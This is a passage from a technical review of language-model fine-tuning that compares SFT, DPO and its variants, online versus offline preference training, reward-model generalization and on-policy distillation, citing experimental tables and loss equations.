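| Geng and colleagues, Llama 8B, average of 8 tests | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Pan and colleagues, Open Assistant data, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 18.7 | 20.9 |
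| Pan and colleagues, UltraFeedback data, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 35.8 | 36.5 |

DPO beats SFT in every row. In the first four, most of its lead comes from SFT making the model worse. DPO's own improvement there was modest, and on AlpacaEval it was smaller than the standard error. In the last two rows, SFT achieved 73% and 97% of DPO's improvement.

Developers of reasoning models have seen the same pattern as Geng and colleagues. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, found that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The team then paired those answers with ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 62.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 67.8% to 75.1% on a coding test. It fell by two points each on another mathematics test and an instruction-following test. Lee,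 Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, also found that SFT on a weak model's mathematical reasoning lowered accuracy, while DPO raised it when those same answers were the preferred ones.

### The reference model and the rejected answer

Even if DPO clearly outperforms SFT on the same preferred answers, that does not show that loss granularity is the cause, because DPO also adds a reference model and a rejected answer as a negative example.

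Other methods show that a preference loss can do without the reference model. SLiC-HF, or sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, uses the loss

L = max[0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)] − λ log π(y_s | x)

as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it. The first part falls to zero once the preferred answer's log-probability leads by δ, much like the max-margin loss in translation. The second part is an SFT loss on y_s, which is either a demonstration or the SFT model's best-ranked answer. The number λ sets its strength.

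SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, drops both the reference model and the SFT term:

L = −log σ((β / |y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, |y|, and trains the preferred answer to score at least γ higher than the rejected one. Geng and colleagues found that training on weak pairs also works with SimPO, so the benefit of those pairs doesn't depend on a reference model.

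All three losses use the rejected answer, and another experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that changing it can greatly change the result. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, whose answers initially averaged 5.9 bold headings, to use a different number. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to make almost every word a heading. When the preferred and rejected answers both had three headings, the average was 6.1. Both DPO runs compared whole answers, and the preferred answers had three headings in both, so the difference came from the rejected answers.

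A theorem by Pan and colleagues explains why DPO can go so far beyond its examples. If preferred answers come independently from a distribution π_w and rejected ones from π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β = 1, the reference probabilities cancel and leave π_w, the distribution that perfect SFT on the preferred answers would produce. A token-level loss and a comparison of whole answers therefore have the same optimum in this case. With β = 0.1, SFT would still reproduce the distribution of preferred answers, but DPO would exaggerate how it differs from the distribution of rejected ones. DPO raises the ratio of an answer's preferred and rejected probabilities to the tenth power, so an answer that is twice as common among preferred answers as among rejected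 ones has its reference probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling.

DPO does not always need labels that correctly judge the whole answer, either. Lee and colleagues built preference pairs from one model's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, covering all four combinations of right and wrong final answers for the preferred and rejected solutions. The model being trained started at about 71.1% accuracy and finished between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, including the one that preferred wrong solutions to right ones. Preferring right to wrong worked best, but only by about a point. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. The gains are small, so some could also come from effects of DPO training unrelated to the pairs' labels.

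### How much the preferred answers explain

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO's success comes mainly from the quality of the preferred answers. When they always rejected the worst of five answers, improving the preferred answer from the second-worst to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they always preferred the best answer, changing the rejected one from the worst to the second-best lowered the score only to 33.6. In another experiment, they kept the preferred answers fixed and widened the quality gap by choosing worse rejected answers. This added 0.8 to 1.4 points, compared with 7.1 to 8.7 for better preferred answers at about the same gap.

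Together with the 97% in the table, these results suggest that a token-level loss on good enough answers can match most of what DPO achieves in chat. DPO kept a clearer lead elsewhere. On UltraFeedback it beat SFT by 3.2 points on a test of general knowledge, 3.3 on instruction following and 5.1 on truthfulness. (Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO approximates SFT on the preferred answers when the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model, but these pairs were fixed.)

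Pan and colleagues also describe the quality of the preferred answers as a ceiling on performance. Geng and colleagues found a counterexample. They used DPO to train the same Tülu model on preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and rejected answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The trained model scored 36.1, about twice as much as the model that wrote the preferred answers and about as much as Pan and colleagues achieved with the best answers they had.

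The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if the size of the gap matters only up to a point. Geng and colleagues found that performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Most of the gaps that Pan and colleagues compared may already have been past that point. How much of DPO's advantage SFT can match therefore seems to depend on the starting model. Imitating the preferred answers brings most of the improvement when they are much better than what the model writes, but it does harm when they are worse, and the improvement then has to come from the contrast with the rejected answers.

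### When the preferred answer loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer's probability drops from 0.18 to 0.09 and the rejected answer's from 0.20 to 0.002. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the model is now half as likely to write the preferred answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse than either. Razin and colleagues called this effect likelihood displacement in 2024.

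It can happen because the two answers share the model's weights. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of their log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the log-probability of the preferred answer in proportion to

|g_w|² − g_w · g_l

The first part is the effect of raising the preferred answer's probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's. If the two gradients point in similar directions and g_l is large enough, the side effect outweighs the first part.

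Displacement isn't always harmful. Making the preferred answers less likely may even help when they are weaker than the model's own. But of the 21 data sets Geng and colleagues tested, only two made the Tülu model worse, and they observed displacement in both. The preferred answers in those two sets came from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion, all much stronger than Tülu. Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour present in both the preferred and the rejected answers.

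The usual repair adds an SFT loss on the preferred answer:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y_w | x)

In a toy experiment in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO drove the probabilities of both answers towards zero. A variant called DPOP, which adds a penalty when the preferred answer loses probability, kept that answer's probability steady while the rejected answer's fell. Adding the SFT term to DPO made the preferred answer more likely. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) tests a mixture of DPO and SFT on full-sized models. The average over eight tests rose from 55.2 to 59.5 for a model built on the Llama 3 8B base, and by 1.7 points to 64.2 for one built on the Instruct version. Those are gains over the starting models, so we can't tell from them how much the SFT term contributed.

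The repair adds a token-level loss back to the method, just as the best translation systems mixed the two kinds of loss. It also makes the method depend on good examples, as SFT does. If the preferred answers were as weak as those in the Llama experiments, the added term would train the model towards the same kind of text that made SFT harmful there.

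## The same loss on fixed answers and on fresh ones

DPO on stored pairs and PPO on fresh answers differ in both the loss and the source of the answers. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and changed only the pairs. Both versions compare whole answers, so the granularity of the policy's loss can't explain a difference between them.

### The experiment

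The task was again Reddit summarization, with the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Swamy and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small open models, and first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 user-written summaries. They then trained two copies of the resulting SFT model on the same set of about 92,900 comparisons, one as an offline DPO policy and the other as a reward model with a single linear output layer.

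For online DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of every post in the comparison data. The reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became the preferred and rejected answers in the DPO loss. The learning rate, batch size and β were the same as for offline DPO, and the starting policy also served as the reference model. All the summaries were written before training began, so they became slightly out of date as training went on.

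GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table gives the win rates (in percent, averaged over three runs) from a revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
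| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Starting from the SFT model, online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both sizes, with the same number of training steps. Extra training doesn't explain the smaller model's 59.3 either, since a second pass over the stored pairs raised offline DPO only to 52.2. Chance can easily move a win rate measured on 600 posts by two points, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. The original version of the paper gives a gap of 10 to 12 points across different amounts of preference data, well above the six in the table.

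The comparison seems fair to offline DPO, because Swamy and colleagues tuned its settings extensively and then reused them for online DPO. To check whether online DPO was merely exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, they also computed the training objective, which combines the fit to the human comparisons with a KL penalty. A round of online DPO improved this objective too.

Offline DPO achieved about four fifths of online DPO's improvement over SFT. This again fits the granularity hypothesis but doesn't isolate the effect of granularity. The remaining fifth needs another explanation, because both methods use the same loss.

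### Why the two methods should agree

In theory, the gap should not exist. A language model can itself act as a reward model if an answer's score is its log-probability, log π(y | x), which is a sum of token scores. Suppose that these token-sum scores can express exactly the same functions as a reward model that scores whole answers. Leaving out the reference model, offline training chooses the policy π̂ that maximizes

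Σ log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x))

over the human comparisons, and reward modeling chooses the reward model r̂ that maximizes

Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Both search the same set of functions for the best fit to the same data, so r̂ = log π̂, assuming there is only one best fit. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the average reward plus the policy's entropy, which takes the place of the KL penalty here:

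E[r̂(x, y) − log π(y | x)] = E[log π̂(y | x) − log π(y | x)], with y sampled from π

The right-hand side is the negative of the KL divergence of π from π̂, so it is highest when π equals π̂. RLHF therefore uses a reward model to reach the same policy that offline training finds directly. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar equivalence between RLHF and DPO with a reference model, under the further assumption that the policy class contains the best unrestricted policies.

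In the toy model, suppose people prefer a right answer (AB or BA) to a wrong one 73% of the time and have no other preferences. A reward model fitted to these choices scores right answers one point above wrong ones. With the entropy bonus, the best policy for that reward gives each right answer a probability of 0.37 and each wrong one 0.13. Offline training makes each right answer e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as each wrong one, which gives the same four probabilities.

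The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, so a shortage of data can't produce the gap by itself.

The experiment contradicts the prediction but doesn't refute the mathematics, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice. Training may stop short of the best fit, and the gain from a second pass suggests that offline DPO did. Swamy and colleagues reply that optimization is equally imperfect in both methods. Alternatively, a reward model with one linear output may learn different functions than a model that scores answers by summing token log-probabilities, even when the rest of the network is identical.

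### A case where fresh answers change nothing

The same paper contains a stricter result about SFT. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs demonstrations but no human comparisons. It treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and a fresh answer from the model as the rejected one, and applies the DPO loss. In a linear version, which replaces the function log σ with a straight line, the expected update is

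E[∇log π(y | x)], with y from the demonstrations, − E[∇log π(y | x)], with y sampled from π

The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own answers, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the policy gradient, so only the SFT update remains. In the toy model, SFT on AB pushes the logit of A as the first token up by 0.4. Linear SPIN also pushes down whatever the model writes, but on average this changes the logit by 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

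Linear SPIN compares whole answers, samples fresh ones and uses negative examples, yet on average it makes exactly the same update as a token-level loss. Ordinary SPIN keeps log σ, which weights all pairs equally at the first step, so it also starts by moving in the SFT direction. Once the policy has moved away from its reference model, the weights differ between pairs and the terms no longer cancel exactly.

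SPIN doesn't score the fresh answers for quality, so it lowers the probability of a good answer as readily as a bad one. Online DPO uses a reward model to tell them apart.

### Do fresh answers help in themselves?

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap, several of which came from comparisons published in 2024.

The most direct is that training on the model's own answers is valuable in itself. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, came to this view after their own experiments with a fixed loss. They used IPO, a relative of DPO:

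L = (log [π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)] − β/2)²

This loss pulls the margin between two answers towards a fixed target. The offline version took its answers from a dataset, while the online version sampled them from the current policy. A separate preference model judged the results in place of people. Because further optimization eventually makes answers worse, Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks, though the difference was smaller on two of them.

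Neither the wider range of answers in online training nor the poor quality of the stored ones convincingly explained the gap. Larger policies didn't remove it. It also persisted when a loss closer to SFT replaced the contrastive loss, so it isn't specific to losses that compare two answers. Offline training did improve when the stored answers were close to what the SFT model would write.

Swamy and colleagues object to this explanation because the labels on fresh answers come from a reward model trained on the old ones. Someone with that reward model and unlimited computing power could calculate the best policy without sampling. This only shows that fresh answers are unnecessary in principle, but a real training run uses a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the result depends on which ones. In translation, Edunov and colleagues got most of their gain from keeping the candidates up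 to date, although the score and the references stayed the same.

Song and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation, based on the KL penalty. The penalty is an average over answers that the policy writes, but an offline method can only calculate probabilities for stored answers. If the policy begins to write answers unlike any in the stored pairs, the offline loss cannot penalize them. They proved that offline methods such as DPO therefore need preference data that cover far more of the possible answers than online methods do.

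Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding a KL penalty calculated on fresh answers to DPO narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and SimPO does well with no reference model. They also note that both versions in their own experiment used the same regularizer. That last argument is weak because it doesn't address Song and colleagues' claim that the same regularizer works less well on stored answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) supports Song's diagnosis and proposes reweighting the stored pairs to estimate the effect of training on the model's own answers.

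Xu and colleagues (2024) compared offline DPO with PPO and argued that offline training is harder to optimize, with more poor solutions where it can get stuck. Their comparison changed both the loss and the data. When the loss is fixed, it's less clear why the same number of fresh pairs should be easier to learn from.

A subtler version of the idea is that redundant examples can reduce the computation needed for learning, just as extra digits make a sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. According to the revised *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. More fresh pairs of the same kind evidently add little, though the test doesn't show what would have happened if the model had kept writing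 new answers as it changed.

### Narrower data for both methods

Reward models can often learn from a wide mixture of answers, and perhaps policies are worse at this. In a maze, for example, a reward model needs only a few routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, each preferred to anything else, while a policy must learn which way to turn in every cell.

If this explained the gap, narrower data should shrink it. To test that, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with pairs of summaries from the SFT model, labeled by GPT-4o. In the revised *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offline DPO on these pairs won 56.8% of comparisons, online DPO starting from the SFT model won 58.8%, and online DPO starting from the offline DPO model won 65.2%. They took the last figure as evidence against the explanation because the gap remained.

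The same numbers can also support the case for fresh answers. Here the stored answers came from the SFT model too, and when online DPO started from that model, its lead fell from about six points to two, which could be due to chance. The large gain came only when the improved policy wrote new summaries. But that run also had an extra round of training, and the figures don't include a second pass of offline DPO. On the human data, a second pass added 2.5 points. GPT-4o also did both the labeling and the judging, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the first table.

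### Whole-answer and token-sum reward models

Granularity matters again in the fifth explanation, but in a different place. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) argued that online training has an advantage when the answers the reward model would score highest lie outside the stored data. This argument assumes that a reward model generalizes to unfamiliar answers better than a policy trained on the same comparisons.

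Swamy and colleagues tested this by training three reward models from the same SFT model. The first scores the whole answer with one linear layer. The second, the token-sum model, sums the answer's token log-probabilities. The third, the DPO model, does the same but subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. The table, from the revised *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, gives each model's likelihood on held-out human comparisons, which is the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Guessing would give 0.5.

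| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Token-sum | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Forcing the score to be a sum over tokens made the reward model worse at predicting preferences. The loss was the same in every case and compared two complete answers. Judging whole answers may therefore help the reward model, but it can't explain why one DPO policy beats another.

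The sum alone has a modest effect, 0.026 for the smaller models and 0.012 for the larger ones, and most of DPO's deficit appears only when the reference model is added. The whole-answer models also had a learning rate ten times as high as the others, and a model that makes cautious predictions gets a low likelihood even if it ranks answers correctly.

A test that depends only on ranking put the models in the same order. Each reward model picked the best of up to 25 summaries, and with enough candidates the whole-answer model's choices won most often and the DPO model's least often. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) also found that whole-answer models were better judges than DPO models when both used the same training settings.

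### A judge that is easier to learn than a writer

Better generalization leaves open why the two kinds of reward model differ. Swamy and colleagues propose that they differ because of a generation-verification gap, meaning that it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. Writing a correct digit in a half-empty grid is harder because one has to know whether the rest can still be filled in, which takes most of the work of solving the puzzle.

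On this account, RLHF first fits a simple reward model to the human comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it. Let R_sim be the set of simple reward models and Π(R_sim) the set of policies that are optimal for at least one of them. If the policy model can express all these policies, RLHF gives the one that best fits the comparisons. Offline DPO searches all policies, including those that are optimal only for very complicated reward models, so it needs more data to find a good one.

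A bound proved by Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of the cost. With |F| candidate preference models, one of them correct, and n comparisons, the error of the best-fitting candidate is at most

2 log(|F| / δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ. Squaring the number of candidates therefore roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee.

A reward model and a policy built from the same network can represent about equally many functions, which is a difficulty for Swamy and colleagues' explanation. They answer that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, regardless of how many complicated ones they can represent. Their explanation therefore requires both that a simple function can judge summaries well and that training finds it.

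Some evidence suggests that a reward model can be simpler than the policy whose outputs it judges. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did almost as well as one the size of the policy when choosing among summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. Using a larger reward model with a small policy brought no visible benefit.

The revised *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also reports results on two tasks where the gap between online and offline training should disappear. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which should be hardly any harder to write than to judge. In the other, the preference labels came from ROUGE-L scores against a human summary that the model never saw. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

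| Training, 1.4 billion parameters | Two-word summaries, win rate (%) | ROUGE-L score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.3 | – |
| Offline DPO | 21.9 | 0.354 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 23.2 | 0.352 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | – | 0.358 |

Online DPO added almost nothing in either case, as Swamy and colleagues had predicted, but other explanations lead to the same predictions. When the policy writes only two words, stored pairs probably cover most of what it would produce, so fresh pairs add little. A whole-answer reward model should also have less of an advantage, because the whole answer is nearly a single token. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict similarity to an unseen text, so any explanation that relies on a good reward model implies that online training would fail there.

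On two-word summaries, offline DPO more than tripled the SFT model's win rate. Loss granularity can hardly explain that gain, because a token is almost the whole answer at that length. Much of the improvement may have come from learning the format, since the SFT model had trained on full-length summaries, while the preference pairs contained two-word summaries by GPT-4o.

A further prediction is that the gap vanishes with unlimited data, when even the complicated object becomes learnable. In the original experiments, the gap stayed roughly constant as the data grew. Swamy and colleagues infer that even the full data set is far too small. They may be right, but then the prediction remains untested.

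### Why a sum of token scores judges worse

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, accept that token-sum reward models usually rank answers less accurately, but reject the explanation that this is because they have to learn to generate answers. A DPO-style score depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is, so a model can score right answers above wrong ones while hardly ever generating a right one. Separating right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ need not raise the total probability of right answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = β, a model that generates a right answer once in a billion attempts could learn to rank every right answer above every wrong one and still generate a right answer fewer than three times in a billion.

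They confirmed this on a problem where finding an answer is believed to be much harder than checking one. The task was to recognize a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The DPO-style reward model identified the correct route in 99.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 98.0% for the whole-answer model, but it produced no correct routes when asked to write them.

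Their own explanation is that token-sum models pay too much attention to the exact words. Suppose training changes only the output layer. One step on a pair (y_w, y_l) then changes a whole-answer model's score for some other answer y′ in proportion to

h(y′) · [h(y_w) − h(y_l)]

where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer. If y′ means much the same as y_w, its representation is probably similar and its score rises, whatever words it uses. In a token-sum model, the change also depends on whether individual tokens match. Next-token probabilities add up to 1, so making one way of expressing agreement more likely takes probability from the others.

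Razin and colleagues trained whole-answer and DPO-style models to prefer four handwritten statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both kinds were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the whole-answer models were still perfect, but the DPO-style models were right only about 2% of the time, meaning they almost always preferred disagreement. This resembles the old complaint that SFT penalizes every good phrasing except the one in the example. Comparing whole answers doesn't fix this if the score still comes from the probabilities of particular tokens.

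With ordinary chat data the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed. After training on UltraFeedback, six language models gave these average accuracies:

| Test comparisons | Whole-answer | DPO-style |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Whole-answer scoring is therefore not always better, and summing over tokens may not be the real problem. Razin and colleagues also trained explicit reward models on the representations of all the tokens instead of only the last one, and this did not explain the gap. Apparently, a score can use every token and still generalize well, as long as it doesn't depend on how likely the model is to write those tokens.

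A weaker form of Swamy and colleagues' explanation could still be true. A generation-verification gap might explain differences between policies trained with DPO and those trained with RLHF, even if it doesn't explain the accuracy of their reward models.

### A better judge without fresh answers

If a whole-answer reward model is part of online training's advantage, an offline method should benefit from one too. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Pythia models on prompts from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue. A larger reward model, rather than people, labeled the comparisons and judged the final answers.

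They trained a whole-answer reward model on the labeled pairs and used it to soften the labels. If the reward model gave an answer a 70% chance of being preferred, the target in the DPO loss moved from 100% toward 70%. The policy was still trained only on the stored answers. Iterative DPO used the same reward model to label fresh answers in three rounds, with a third of the prompts in each. The table shows results with different shares of the training labels reversed. Each result is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred answers in the data.

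| Training | No labels reversed | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Offline DPO with softened labels | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With accurate labels, the softened version closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO in win rate, and about a third in average reward. Softening every label by a fixed amount made offline DPO worse, so the benefit came from the reward model's judgments. A DPO model was a less effective teacher than a whole-answer model.

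Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason when they trained both kinds of model on randomly reversed preferences. The DPO model memorized the meaningless labels completely, but the whole-answer model, with the same network and training, did no better than guessing. The two kinds of model evidently don't learn the same functions equally easily, which is one way the equivalence theorem can fail in practice. The result also fits the idea that a whole-answer reward model effectively searches a smaller set of candidates.

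The other half of the gap remained while the answers were fixed. Other recent work also finds an advantage for fresh answers. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports that online and mixed methods clearly beat offline ones on three chat tests. Its method outperformed standard online DPO with 58% as many fresh, labeled answers, by generating them mainly for prompts where the policy had most to gain. *Humanline* (2025) reports that online DPO closes much but not all of the gap with PPO, so fresh answers and a reward model may not be the only things that matter.

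The usefulness of fresh answers also depends on how accurately the reward model labels them. With 30% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO did worse than the offline method with softened labels. With 45% reversed, each round made the policy worse, and the final policy's answers beat the starting model's only 17% of the time.

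## Keeping the token-level loss and changing the text or its weights

If the token-level loss explains why SFT does worse than reinforcement learning, SFT should do worse whatever text it trains on. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 keep that loss but change the text or the weight of each token, and in most of them SFT catches up. Nearly all use mathematics or other questions with checkable answers, so they compare SFT with RLVR, and their results apply to RLHF only by analogy.

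### Fresh answers and the plain SFT loss

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Developers can shorten this reasoning by adding a reward for brevity to GRPO, the variant of REINFORCE that compares a group of answers to the same question. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, took GRPO apart until only SFT remained:

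1. They dropped the KL penalty, which guards against errors in a learned reward model, because software can check correctness and length directly.
2. They stopped dividing rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which exaggerates small differences when nearly all the answers score the same.
3. They gave a reward of 1 to a correct answer within a length limit and 0 to any other, without subtracting the group's average.

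This leaves rejection sampling fine-tuning, with its ordinary SFT loss. At each step, the model writes eight new answers per question and trains on the correct ones of up to 3,500 tokens. Zhao and colleagues call this on-policy SFT. They also divide every answer's loss by the length of the longest answer in the batch. When they instead divided by each answer's own length, which gives extra weight to the tokens of short answers, training collapsed after about 250 steps.

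They applied the method to two small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. They compared it with five reinforcement learning methods that reward brevity, and with concise self-training, which applies SFT to a fixed set of the model's own short answers. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests and the average number of tokens per answer.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
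|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 10,178 | 73.3 | 8,199 |
| Concise self-training | 55.6 | 7,892 | 71.6 | 8,089 |
| ThinkPrune (RL) | 56.8 | 2,806 | 69.7 | 4,188 |
| O1-Pruner (RL) | 57.2 | 4,787 | 72.8 | 7,162 |
| L1 (RL) | 57.8 | 2,268 | 67.3 | 2,356 |
| ER-RL (RL) | 58.3 | 5,811 | 71.7 | 5,472 |
| LASER (RL) | 59.8 | 4,909 | 72.8 | 3,660 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9 | 2,186 | 72.8 | 2,454 |

No reinforcement learning method was more accurate than on-policy SFT at either model size. Only L1 on the larger model produced shorter answers, and its accuracy was 5.5 points lower. ThinkPrune is the closest comparison because it uses the same reward inside GRPO. On-policy SFT was more accurate than ThinkPrune, produced shorter answers, and converged in about 30% of the time.

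To find out why, Zhao and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on older answers. They generated and filtered a dataset in the same way, with as many questions as on-policy SFT uses in 50 steps, and trained on it for one pass. They repeated this seven times. On one of the mathematics tests, answers became only modestly shorter and accuracy fell substantially. The loss and the filter were the same as before, so the damage came from training on text that the model had written up to 50 steps earlier. The effect is surprisingly large for so short a delay, and the evidence is a single curve. Settings chosen for fresh answers may also have worked poorly with older ones.

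These results are evidence that a token-level loss can match reinforcement learning. They leave open whether judging whole answers matters, because the filter itself judges whole answers. The task was also easy for SFT, since the models could already solve the problems and only had to favour the shorter of their own solutions.

### A grade for every token

On-policy distillation has no judge of whole answers at all. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. As Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes the method, the grade for a token is

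log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t)

and a policy gradient step multiplies each token's gradient by that token's grade. If the student gives "1923" a probability of 0.3 after "The bridge opened in" and the teacher gives it 0.01, the grade is −3.4. A token that the teacher finds twice as likely as the student does gets +0.7. On average over the student's answers, the grades add up to the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so they reach their maximum of zero when the two models agree. Each token's grade affects only that token, and nothing that happens later in the answer changes it.

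In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low grades to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens. A reward for the final answer would have penalized the whole text without locating the mistake.

The signal is therefore finer than in reinforcement learning, but the text still comes from the model. If reinforcement learning owed its success to judging whole answers, this method should do worse. Thinking Machines Lab started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. By extrapolation, further SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same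 score. Distillation cost about 9 times less than that if the teacher's answers for SFT already existed, and about 30 times less if someone had to generate them. The Qwen team's own figures, which the lab reprints, include reinforcement learning:

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0 | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
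| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

The comparison favors distillation because the teacher had already been trained. The lab removed part of this advantage in another experiment by training a Qwen3 base model with reinforcement learning, then using the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's score in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Even a single prompt, with 5,120 graded answers, was enough to come close to the teacher's score.

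So a token-level signal could pass on nearly everything the model had learned from reinforcement learning, at least as far as that test could measure. But the signal could not have discovered it, because the information about which ways of solving problems succeed came from the whole-answer reward. The lab describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for such methods.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will be a good teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already seen in training.

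### Moving given answers towards the model

If the model never solves a problem, training on its own answers can't help, because there is no correct answer to keep. An expert's solution avoids this but may be unlike anything the model would write. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, rewrite the expert's solutions before training so that they stay correct but are closer to what the model would be likely to write.

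The model first drafts a solution with the expert's version in view. The software then cuts the draft at a random point, and the model writes a new ending, again with the expert's version in view. Call the old draft y and the new one y′. The software accepts the new draft with probability

min{1, [p(y′) q(y | y′)] / [p(y) q(y′ | y)]}

where p is the model's probability for a draft when it sees only the question, and q is the probability of proposing one draft from the other. The first ratio favours text that the model would have written unaided, and the second corrects for drafts that come up more often simply because of how the model proposes them. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample from directly.

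If every draft is correct and the process runs long enough, the drafts follow the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. In the toy model, a dataset containing only AB would become 47% AB and 53% BA, the same mixture that rejection sampling produces. Unlike rejection sampling, this method doesn't need the model to succeed unaided. In practice, it runs for only ten rounds on each block of text and relies on the prompt to keep the drafts correct.

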